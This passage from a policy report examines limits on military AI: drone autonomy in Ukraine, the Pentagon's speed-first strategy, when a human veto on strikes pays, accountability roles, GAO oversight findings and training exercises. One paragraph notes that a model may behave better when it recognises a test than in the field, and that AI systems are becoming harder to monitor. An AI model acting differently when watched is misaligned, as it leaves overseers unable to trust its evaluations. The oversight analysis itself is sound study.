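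That May, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had struck the village of Velykyi Burluk. They had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, and they formed a circle before diving. If the targets were civilian and nobody was steering, the software may not be able to tell a delivery van from a military one. Alternatively, Russia may have programmed the drones to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use such vehicles. Better AI could fix poor recognition, but it would only make drones programmed to attack civilian vehicles more effective.

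Ukraine kept people closer to the decision in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The quadcopters' AI could correct their course after they lost the signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. Janes describes other Ukrainian drones that attack a pre-selected target by themselves, which makes jamming less useful.

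With these drones, a person chooses the target before the link fails. This works well for a bomber parked on an airfield, which will probably still be there three minutes later. A lorry moving at 60 km/h could be 3 km away by then, and the drone would have to work out whether the vehicle it finds is the same one. An army with better recognition software may be tempted to lengthen the gap between choosing and striking, from the last seconds of a dive to several minutes of searching. If the gap keeps growing, the army will end up with something like the launcher hunter without having decided to build one.

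An army can also keep the limit by launching more drones. Suppose jamming breaks the link to 60 of every 100 drones before their final approach. If the limit makes those drones abort, only 40 strike, so the army needs 250 drones for 100 strikes. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so it could probably afford another 150 cheap ones. Finding the crews would be harder, since each drone takes three to six people. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid jamming, but the cable limits their range and can snag.

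### The cost of waiting

Waiting for human approval also does more harm when an enemy acts faster. If a launcher needs five minutes to fire and drive away, a strike that takes ten minutes to approve will arrive after it has left. The same delay mattered less when an army took an hour to find the launcher, because the strike would have missed anyway.

The Pentagon's leaders make a similar argument about how quickly they adopt AI. The Pentagon issued three memos on AI on 9 January 2026, and Hegseth gave a speech on the subject three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy, published under the Pentagon's newer name (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and orders staff to measure how fast projects deploy. He wants suppliers' latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release.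 He lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The board's power, read literally, could extend to Directive 3000.09, which is policy and not statute. But the strategy does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary, argues that the strategy turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". That seems right about the board, since a team that dislikes a requirement can now ask the board every month to remove it.

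Hegseth also writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what people intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he accepts that some military AI will misbehave. Managers also use the word to mean agreement between offices. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the spoken version of the line alongside Hegseth's complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", so he may have meant that projects should stop waiting for everyone to agree. The two meanings are related because the Pentagon relies heavily on committees and sign-offs to find out whether a system does what people intend.

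There is a good argument for deploying quickly, because troops who wait two years for a better tool fight with a worse one in the meantime, and some may die as a result. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every engagement. But Hegseth compares two risks without measuring either. His strategy calls for figures on deployment speed, use and effect on missions but not, in its public text, on wrong targets or unintended behaviour.

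The Pentagon may not always collect such figures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six said their teams had found risks in using the projects in operations, according to NPR, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. But if nobody monitors a tool in use, the Pentagon cannot learn whether moving fast was the smaller risk.

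A race can also leave both sides worse off. If two armies drop the same check, neither gains an advantage, and both make more mistakes. They could agree to keep the check, but neither could easily verify that the other's drones still wait for permission, because the difference may be a line of code.

Money adds to the pressure. The Pentagon set up its autonomous warfare group in late 2025 with $225 million and then sought roughly $54 billion for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units so that they and engineers can adapt their drones quickly. A unit that changes its drones every few weeks will struggle to fit in any lengthy review.

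The Pentagon can speed up some work without weakening any limit. CSIS recommends experimenting with autonomy in military exercises in places the United States controls. Under Directive 3000.09, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so units could learn a great deal from them before senior officials decide whether to allow a weapon in combat.

### Does a human veto still pay?

As software becomes more accurate, the case for letting a person veto each strike gets weaker. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes, and reviewers stop half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, the reviewers stop five wrong strikes and 4.5 right ones on average. If only 1% are wrong, they stop 0.5 wrong strikes and 4.95 right ones.

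| Software's error rate | Wrong strikes prevented, per 100 | Right strikes lost, per 100 | The veto pays if a wrong strike is worse than a missed one by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.75 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 4.95 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5.0 | 100 |

In general, with *e*, *c* and *r* standing as before for the error rate and the shares of wrong and right outputs that reviewers reject, the veto pays when a wrong strike is more than

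*r*(1 − *e*) / (*ce*)

times as bad as a missed one. The reviewers in the table are equally good in every row. Their results get worse only because they have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct strikes to spoil.

For some targets, a mistaken strike is easily ten times as bad as a missed one. Hitting a school full of children is far more than ten times as bad as leaving one naval building standing for another day. Defence against missiles is different, because a crew that wrongly holds fire may lose everyone on the base. A commander therefore needs to compare the harms for each kind of target, because accuracy figures don't measure them.

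The table also treats every vetoed strike as lost for good. If a unit can check the target again and later carry out four in five of the correct strikes that were vetoed, then at a 1% error rate it loses only 0.99 correct strikes per 100 to review, and the veto is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least about twice as bad as a missed one. A second check is possible for a warehouse but not for a launcher that is about to drive off.

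Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskier strikes. Suppose 20 of the 100 are near homes, where the software is wrong 4% of the time, and the other 80 are in open country, where it is wrong 0.25% of the time. The overall error rate is still 1%. Near homes, the veto prevents half of the 0.8 expected wrong strikes, or 0.4, and blocks 0.96 right ones, so it is worth keeping if a wrong strike is at least 2.4 times as bad as losing a right one. In open country, the factor is about 40. A unit could sensibly keep the veto near homes and drop it in open country, especially as a mistake near homes is likely to kill more people.

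### Why a low error rate can mislead

Mistakes can cluster even when the average error rate is low. At a 1% error rate, 5,000 strikes include 50 wrong ones, which might all happen on one snowy day when the software starts mistaking buses for launchers. If reviewers had a 50% chance of catching each mistake, they would still let about 25 through. But if the unit switched the software off as soon as a reviewer rejected a bus, it would hit only about one bus on average. This works only if the reviewers aren't all misled by the same picture and the unit treats a rejected strike as a warning about the next one.

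Autonomous weapons that share software can repeat a mistake very quickly. If Beskrestnov's account of Velykyi Burluk is right and the V2Us misidentified their targets, one kind of error sent seven warheads into the same village.

The enemy will also try to raise the error rate. Once it learns that the software detects launch rails, it can hide them under a tarpaulin or bolt pipes to the roof of a bus to imitate them. Decoys fool people too, so a human reviewer helps most when they have other evidence that the enemy would have to fake separately.

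Even without deception, accuracy in tests may not carry over to war. If software with a tested error rate of 1% is wrong 10% of the time in a new country, the veto again stops more wrong strikes than right ones. A commander who had removed the veto because of the test would have to notice the change before restoring it. That requires the kind of monitoring that three of the ten officials in the watchdog's survey could not confirm.

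Finally, someone has to answer for a wrong strike. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) examines how armed forces can adopt AI while preserving ethical judgment and legal accountability. It explores measures including meaningful human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a system's life. Accountability is a strong reason to make someone responsible for strikes, but a weaker reason to give that person a veto over each one. Ramos could answer for the shot that wounded two Rangers because he knew what he had authorised and why. A commander who understands a weapon and sets its area, targets and time limit can also answer for what it does, even if nobody approves each attack.

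These replies seem strong enough to keep the veto for planned strikes near civilians until results from the field, not just from tests, show that the veto does more harm than good. They are weaker for missile defence, where a reviewer may have neither the time nor any independent evidence.

### When the weapon is a network of programs

AI agents, which often work by operating other software, fit badly into rules written for single weapons. The Agent Network, a project in the January strategy, is meant to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall under Directive 3000.09.

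Suppose one AI agent lists the vehicles in drone video, another compares the list with intelligence reports, and a third picks the nearest loitering munition and sends it the coordinates. No person has chosen the target, yet none of the agents is a weapon in the ordinary sense. The munition attacks only the target it receives, so its makers may have classed it as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from senior review.

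The directive arguably covers this already, because it defines an operator as a person and bars commanders from switching a weapon to autonomous use without approval. But this protection works only if someone recognises that connecting two programs amounts to such a switch. The engineers who connect them may think of it as a software update, and the officials who are familiar with the munition may never hear about it.

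CSIS proposes a wider definition that would treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as the weapon. It would cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether the agent is in a munition or in the software that commands one. Ukraine's Delta is similar to the software CSIS has in mind. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. CSIS expects such software to eventually make decisions along the whole chain, from detecting a target to choosing and using a weapon.

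Testing the whole chain of programs would also reveal errors that separate tests miss. If five programs are each right 98% of the time, the chain is right only about 90% of the time, assuming that their mistakes are independent and that any mistake spoils the result. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in the field, which makes a good result weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

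CSIS is less clear about where the chain ends. Its definition applies only to agents that can select and engage targets, but CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". That might include an agent that schedules ammunition deliveries, and a few senior officials could not review every such program. It would be more practical to treat a chain as one weapon whenever no person has to act between detection and strike, and to review it again when someone adds or replaces a part. This would still leave out software like Maven when a person approves each target, so such software would need its own rules.

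CSIS finds some support for its proposal in the White House memorandum NSPM-11, which requires software as well as munitions to be controllable. The wider definition would determine which systems officials must examine first, but it is not meant to delay such systems. CSIS wants the government to own the software that coordinates drones, put it into use soon, and build in ways to evaluate how it behaves and where it fails. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose remit includes how far the Pentagon should go with more advanced agents.

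### What holds the limits in place

Commanders have their own reasons for wanting limits. An officer cannot safely send a platoon into a village if a drone swarm overhead might attack whatever moves there. Just Security points out that militaries often use less autonomy than their weapons allow, partly because the weapons may still react badly to unexpected surroundings, be hacked or hit the wrong thing. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target after losing the link to their operators, but operators still flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. This restraint may not last, because commanders need weapons that behave predictably, and if software becomes predictable enough, they may no longer see any need for an operator.

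Allies can insist on limits when they share airspace or lend bases. Britain lost a Tornado crew to an American Patriot, so it has good reason to ask how the next automatic system will recognise British aircraft. CSIS also worries that allied governments might refuse a particular company's software, which is one reason it wants the government to own the system. But allies want different things, and a country that expects Russian jamming may want drones that need no communications link.

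Law restrains officials more reliably than policy because they cannot waive it to move faster. The Barrier Removal Board has no power to waive statutes, so it could not remove a testing rule that Congress had written into law. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would protect some of the directive's testing rules in this way, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the officials whom the bill's standard of human judgment is supposed to restrain could still interpret that standard themselves.

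What the law of armed conflict requires may change as AI improves, though the law does not become looser. If software became clearly better than people at spotting a school, a lawyer could argue that a commander who had the software but didn't use it had failed to take a feasible precaution. The law could then favour more use of AI in checking targets, but that would not settle who should make the final decision.

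Public opinion also sets limits, but mainly for fully autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images of supply routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

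The fully autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the one-to-seven scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The paper elsewhere gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put even Britain above it. The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect people to object more strongly to an offensive one.

The best predictor of support was how beneficial people thought AI was for society. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses combined, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with overall support, though it clearly predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system. Acceptance of military uses may therefore grow if AI keeps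 becoming more useful in everyday life, although a survey taken at one time cannot show that seeing AI as beneficial causes people to support its military uses.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs the technology because its rivals will have it, which is close to Hegseth's argument about a race. They also suggest that people who consider AI very important may rate both its risks and its benefits highly. The survey does not show which explanation is right.

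The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. It also predates the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, so opinions may since have changed. In January, people in all nine countries surveyed were more comfortable with AI that identifies targets for future air strikes than with a weapon that attacks by itself. Public pressure may therefore do least to restrict the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 also does not cover.

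## Who in a defence organisation is responsible for keeping the limits?

Many people in a defence organisation share responsibility for keeping limits on AI, but only a few can stop a project. In the United States, those few are mainly commanders, programme managers, the senior officials who review autonomous weapons, and Congress. Most testers, lawyers and responsible AI staff can warn them but not overrule them.

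### Ten roles and what each can stop

Suppose the Pentagon is buying the launcher hunter, the munition that searches for rocket launchers without a radio link.

| Role | What they decide | What they can stop | Authority or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Whether to use the weapon, where and for how long | Its use by their own forces | Authority |
| Operator | Whether to launch it | One launch; nothing once it is in the air | Authority, briefly |
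| Programme manager | Schedule, spending and when a version is ready | Delivery of a version, unless a superior objects | Authority |
| Developer | How the software works | Nothing, beyond reporting a fault or refusing to build a feature | Advice |
| Independent tester | Whether a test is good enough, and what its results show | An inadequate test, on major programmes | Mostly advice |
| Legal adviser | Whether a weapon or an attack is lawful | In practice a new weapon, but not an attack | Some of each |
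| Responsible AI staff | What good practice looks like | Nothing | Advice |
| Senior review board | Whether an autonomous weapon may enter development and reach troops | The weapon, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | Authority |
| Inspector general | What to investigate | Nothing | Advice |
| Legislature | What the law forbids and what gets money | Any project | Authority, but slow |

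The people most likely to notice a fault have little power to act on it. A developer may know that the software confuses cranes with launchers, and an operator may have watched it happen, but neither can hold back the next delivery. The programme manager can, and usually doesn't need permission to delay it by a month. But superiors tend to judge programme managers on cost and delivery dates, so each delay counts against the manager who orders it.

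Programme managers also depend on experts who may not be available. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that some officials interviewed about buying AI had trouble reaching data scientists and other specialists who could evaluate contractors' proposals. A manager without such help has to rely on the supplier's claims about how well a classifier works.

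Testers' one real power on major weapons programmes is that operational tests cannot begin until the director of the Pentagon's operational test office approves the test plan. The director must also report the results to Congress before full production, but the Pentagon may still buy a weapon that does badly. That is reasonable in principle, because a mediocre weapon may be better than none and testers are not responsible for winning the war. But a bad result therefore stops a weapon only if somebody else acts on it.

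A commander can also ignore a lawyer's advice on a strike, though a sensible one would hesitate. A lawyer who reviews a new weapon has something closer to a veto, because Directive 3000.09 requires a completed legal review before the weapon is fielded.

Inspectors general can demand documents and publish what they find, but they can only recommend changes. In a 2024 evaluation, the Department of War Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's AI office needed to act "to ensure effective governance going forward". In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, then the department's inspector general, along with the inspectors general of many other agencies. The dismissals had no known connection with AI, but they show that an official whose job is to criticise the department has little protection.

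### Why one legal review is rarely enough

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while the state is studying, developing, buying or adopting the weapon, so lawyers should start the review well before delivery. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The article does not specify who must do the review or what evidence they need. It does not require states to publish the result, and no outside body checks the review.

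The lawyers would probably approve the launcher hunter with conditions, which might allow its use over desert but not over a town. They would base this decision on how the munition behaved in tests. An artillery shell behaves much the same for decades, so one review can last as long as the shell does. But a software update can change what the launcher hunter attacks without changing its wings, warhead or name.

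An update can reduce the total number of mistakes and still make the legal problem worse. Suppose an area contains 9,900 vehicles that are not launchers, including 200 buses that may each carry fifty people. The version the lawyers approved misidentifies 1% of each kind of vehicle as launchers, or two buses and 97 others. An update halves the rate for the others but raises it to 10% for buses. The software now misidentifies about 69 vehicles instead of 99, so the engineers can truthfully report about 30% fewer mistakes. But 20 of the 69 are buses, ten times as many as before.

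Lawyers could not review every update in full. If engineers release one every three weeks and a review takes three months, about four more will come out before the lawyers finish. Holding back updates is also risky, since one may fix a dangerous fault.

Approving a range of behaviour would be more practical for lawyers than approving a single version. They could specify the type of target, the terrain and a maximum error rate for each kind of vehicle, with separate figures for buses and ambulances. Every new version would have to pass the same tests before release. Any version that failed would go back to the lawyers, as would any plan to use the munition against a new target or in a new region. The directive already requires senior officials to review a weapon again after a substantial change, and the legal review could use the same triggers. Somebody other than the developer should decide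 whether a change requires review.

States may also disagree on whether Article 36 covers software like the launcher classifier, which flags vehicles for analysts and attacks nothing itself. The article's phrase "means or method of warfare" is broad, and arguably covers a program that largely determines which vehicles an army attacks. A state that reads the phrase more narrowly can use the program without a weapon review, though its commanders must still obey the law in every strike.

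### The Pentagon's offices

The Pentagon's policy office leads the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which helps the senior officials who review autonomous weapons. The group examines proposals on the officials' behalf and advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior review. It cannot approve or reject anything, but it probably has a good deal of influence, because busy officials are unlikely to reopen a question their staff consider settled.

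The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for AI in general. According to GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the office issues guidance on responsible AI, while the services and agencies carry out that guidance and find the staff to do so. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was meant both to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring and to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers". Another branch tests AI uses against existing policy in what it calls "sandboxes", to find gaps and safety problems.

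Until August 2025 the head of the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The Pentagon then placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He oversees both the people who bring AI into use and the people who are supposed to check that it is trustworthy. His position also gives him a seat in the first review of autonomous weapons. One advantage of the move is that responsible AI staff who work near the engineers may hear about a project early. But if the two groups disagree, the decision now falls first to an official whose main job is to develop technology.

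On 18 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the new name gives it no new power to stop a project. The announcement, which appears alongside Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026), says the change follows President Trump's direction to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. It says the office's job is to put tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale" and that existing programmes will continue.

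DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes a provision in the fiscal 2026 defence act that gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must propose how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at any intellectual task. It must also consider how such systems would affect commanders' oversight of their missions, and whether people could override the systems. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027.

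Formally, the committee only studies and recommends, but its members are powerful. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-in-command of each service sits on it. The vice chairman takes part in both rounds of the senior weapons review, and the deputy secretary can waive that review. If those two agree on what human override should mean, they can largely put that definition into practice themselves.

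### A command that buys what it fights with

The Autonomous Warfare Command would concentrate authority differently. According to Vincent, it is to have "service-like authorities", which normally include buying equipment and training forces, as the Army and Navy do. Hegseth said the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Owen West, who runs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing for the command. The Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress.

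The services are reorganising too. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each will set up its own component of the new command. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth had already ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned weapons and defences. In October the Army decided to rename its Futures and Concepts Command the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. It also plans to try out autonomous units in each of its five corps, including an artillery battery and a reconnaissance company.

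Combining buyers and users could make weapons safer in one respect. A commander whose own troops have to fly beneath a faulty drone swarm has a strong reason to reject it, and can send it back without waiting for another office to rewrite a contract. But the same commander will also want many drones quickly, and may have promised them to Congress when asking for the money. Somebody in a separate organisation, with no stake in that promise, might ask about the buses.

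The Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. According to the Arms Control Association, the command's duties would include training, doctrine and operational use. The draft keeps testing in the operational test office, outside the command, which seems the right arrangement.

### The GAO's ten projects

GAO's October report, which a Senate committee requested in 2024, is the most detailed public account of how the Pentagon's responsible AI rules work in practice. GAO surveyed the Pentagon's five armed services and five other bodies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

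| What officials told GAO | Out of ten |
|---|---|
| They had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs after deployment | 3 |
| Their organisation had set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Their organisation had taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance | 7 |

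The six projects with known risks may be no worse than the other four. Teams using the Pentagon's method are supposed to look for risks, and a target-recognition tool with none would be very unusual. It would be more useful to know how thoroughly the other four teams looked.

The four projects with unaligned requirements are a clearer problem. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that none of their requirements matched the tenets. Their engineers may still do careful work, but a tester can't fail a tool for lacking something its specification doesn't require. The teams also haven't broken a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, though the Pentagon had signalled that staff should follow them.

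Ten projects is a small sample when the Pentagon had counted 378 by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO warns that its results do not represent the whole department. Even if it had picked the ten at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have decided who will monitor the tool in use. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

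The officials answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy. The strategy therefore cannot have caused the gaps, and the survey cannot show whether the strategy has since widened them.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from across the department are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the department ran into problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble learning from others' practices while they built their own governance system. The council has since resumed its meetings, but it has no charter that sets out its members'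 duties or how often they meet, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

Two complaints in the survey are specific to military work. The Marine Corps reported that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on targeting takes place. The Air Force reported that it could not find out enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A reviewer with a good checklist may therefore be unable to use it on a classified system or get the answers it requires from the supplier.

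### Three people for 378 projects

In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten responsible AI posts in its AI office, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. That is 126 known projects for each person, with less than two working days a year for each project. With all ten filled, each person would have about 38 projects and almost six days for each. The services and agencies have their own responsible AI leads, so the central staff do not have to review everything. But those leads turn to the central staff for help, and officials in the survey said more access to such expertise would make it easier for them to use AI responsibly.

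The shortage may help explain the slow progress of the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. Of its 64 tasks, 29 were unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after publication. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. A department without this information will struggle to work out how many specialists it lacks.

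GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and that it address the division's need for staff. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and cooperation.

The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email. It had not acted on them by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. A stronger reason to doubt that it will act is that AI office officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office reorganised. The Pentagon could write a charter quickly, so progress on staffing will better show whether it means to follow the advice.

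### Cuts to testing and civilian protection

The operational test office had about 94 staff in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 and stop using contractors. He wrote in a memo that a review had found the office did redundant work that no law required, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The later budget request would shrink the office further, cutting its funding by two-thirds.

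The complaint about redundancy has some basis, because each service has its own operational testers, who do most of the practical work, while the central office checks their plans and results. This check matters most when a service badly wants a weapon, since its testers answer to the same chief as the people buying it. AI also adds to the work. A tank needs a major operational test every few years, while a drone whose software changes every three weeks might need some testing 17 times a year. If the Pentagon expects half the staff to manage this, it needs a plan for automating tests or for deciding which updates to examine.

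The U.S. House of Representatives' December text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill has a section on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports. Congress can protect an office's existence and duties this way, but the office also needs enough staff to carry out those duties.

The office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians has the same weakness. The Pentagon cannot abolish it on its own because it exists by law, but Hegseth cut it back severely. He has defended this publicly in more general terms than he used for shrinking the test office. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised to end "overbearing rules of engagement" and give troops more freedom to fight. Commanders do sometimes face rules that protect nobody and put their own soldiers at risk. But civilian-harm specialists also find out who lives near a target and which records are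 out of date, and commanders need that information under any rules of engagement.

The present evidence does not justify blaming these cuts for the strike on the school in Minab, because doubts about the site's label reportedly go back to 2019, before the office existed. The strike is still a good argument for having such specialists, because officers busy planning the next strike will tend to put off the dull work of questioning old labels.

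### Britain's named officers and NATO's board

Britain relies more on naming the person responsible. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. Each officer answers for how the organisation's projects apply the ministry's ethical principles. If a British launcher classifier had no monitoring plan, an investigator would know to ask that officer why.

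The Pentagon's services and agencies have appointed responsible AI leads as well, which was one of the first tasks they completed from the 2022 plan. The British post seems stronger because the ministry makes a senior officer responsible, while the American leads mainly support other people's work. Neither post has much independence. A British officer who delays a popular project has to explain the delay to the head of the organisation that wants it, and may not have the power to refuse the project despite being easy to blame for it.

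NATO created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022. Member states send experts to the board, which helps turn the alliance's AI principles into practical guidance, including a certification standard for responsible AI tools. The board does not approve or reject the weapons that members buy. A common standard could still have some effect, because an ally might refuse to share airspace or data with a system that does not meet it.

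### When a tester finds a fault on Tuesday

Suppose a tester finds that the new version of the launcher classifier flags one bus in ten as a launcher, three days before a unit expects to receive it. The tester tells the programme manager, who can hold it back. If the manager decides to deliver it anyway, the tester has few places to go. The senior review board has no authority over the classifier because it is not a weapon. The operational test office may not be following such a small project. Responsible AI staff can write to the manager, who is free to disagree. An inspector general or a congressional committee might take up the matter, though probably months later.

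The other person who can stop the new version is the unit's commander, who may not be told about the fault involving the buses. So the decision rests with two people who both want the classifier. The same fault in the launcher hunter would at least raise the question of whether the weapon had changed enough to need a new senior review.

The tester could be allowed to block a release unless a named official more senior than the programme manager overrules them in writing. Testers can be wrong, and troops sometimes need a flawed tool urgently, so the official should be able to overrule them quickly. The official would have to read the tester's finding before signing, and send it to the commander with the software.

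## What are military personnel taught about responsible AI?

Most AI training in the US military teaches people to use AI tools, especially chatbots. Far fewer people seem to learn how to design, test or buy a tool so that it stays within its limits. The White House ordered a curriculum for the national security agencies by 3 October 2026, but there is no public sign of it, and in December the Pentagon was still creating basic compulsory training.

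### An exercise for each job

People in different jobs need different skills to keep an AI tool within its limits. A hypothetical exercise for each job can be based on the launcher classifier and the launcher hunter.

Operators have to recognise when a tool is being used outside the conditions in which it was tested. An instructor could show an analyst 40 clips of drone video with a classifier's alerts, including ten clips from outside those conditions. Some of the ten would be obvious, such as video of snow. Others would look normal, and only a label in the corner would show that the drone carried a different camera. The analyst would decide for each clip whether to rely on the classifier. To pass, they might have to catch at least nine of the ten and reject no more than three of the other 30. The limit on rejections would prevent an analyst from passing by rejecting every clip.

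A commander has to set the launcher hunter's limits before it takes off, because nobody can change them afterwards. Suppose refugees are 6 km from the edge of the search area and walking towards it at 4 km/h. They will arrive in an hour and a half, so the usual two-hour search would put them at risk. The commander writes an order that fixes the area, the time by which every flight must end, and the events that cancel a launch. An officer who has not spoken to the commander then uses the order to decide whether to launch in five new situations, including one where lorries have picked up the refugees. The commander passes if the flights end well before the refugees could arrive and the officer makes the five decisions the commander wanted.

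Developers learn to turn a principle into a requirement and a test. For the principle that people must be able to switch a tool off, a trainee might write, "Within 60 seconds of a withdrawal order, no workstation shows new alerts from the withdrawn version, including any workstation that reconnects later." To test this, the trainee withdraws a version while three of 20 workstations are offline, then reconnects them. The instructor prepares two copies of the software, one with a fault that restores the withdrawn version when a workstation reconnects. The trainee passes if a colleague can run the test from written instructions and only the faulty copy fails it.

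Testers need to make a tool fail before an enemy does. In their exercise, the trainee has 50 test runs to find a hidden fault in a classifier. The classifier misses 30% of launchers when the sun is low and almost none otherwise, and a tenth of the available clips have low sun. If the trainee picks clips at random, about five will have low sun and the classifier will miss one or two launchers, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck. A better plan is to run four clips in each of five conditions, including low sun, then spend the other 30 runs on whichever condition produced a miss. The first round has about a three-in-four chance of exposing the fault, and 30 more clips with low sun would then produce about nine more misses. Since a good plan can still fail by chance, the instructor should grade the plan as well as the result.

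Lawyers need to question a classifier's error rates, but they don't need to know how to build one. Suppose a test report states that the launcher hunter never mistook an ambulance for a launcher. If the testers used 60 ambulances, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, or one ambulance in 20. A trainee passes by asking how many ambulances the testers used, getting a tester to explain what that number means, and refusing to clear the weapon for use near a hospital until there is better evidence.

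Buyers practice writing oversight into contracts, starting with a draft clause in which the supplier promises to "support human oversight", which commits it to almost nothing. The trainee rewrites the clause so that the government can test every new version of the system before accepting it, return to an earlier one, keep the logs and see error rates for each type of vehicle. A colleague then plays the supplier's lawyer and looks for a way to deliver an untested update or withhold the logs without breaking the contract. If the colleague finds one, the trainee revises the clause again.

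Only the first two exercises are about using a tool.

### The 2020 education strategy

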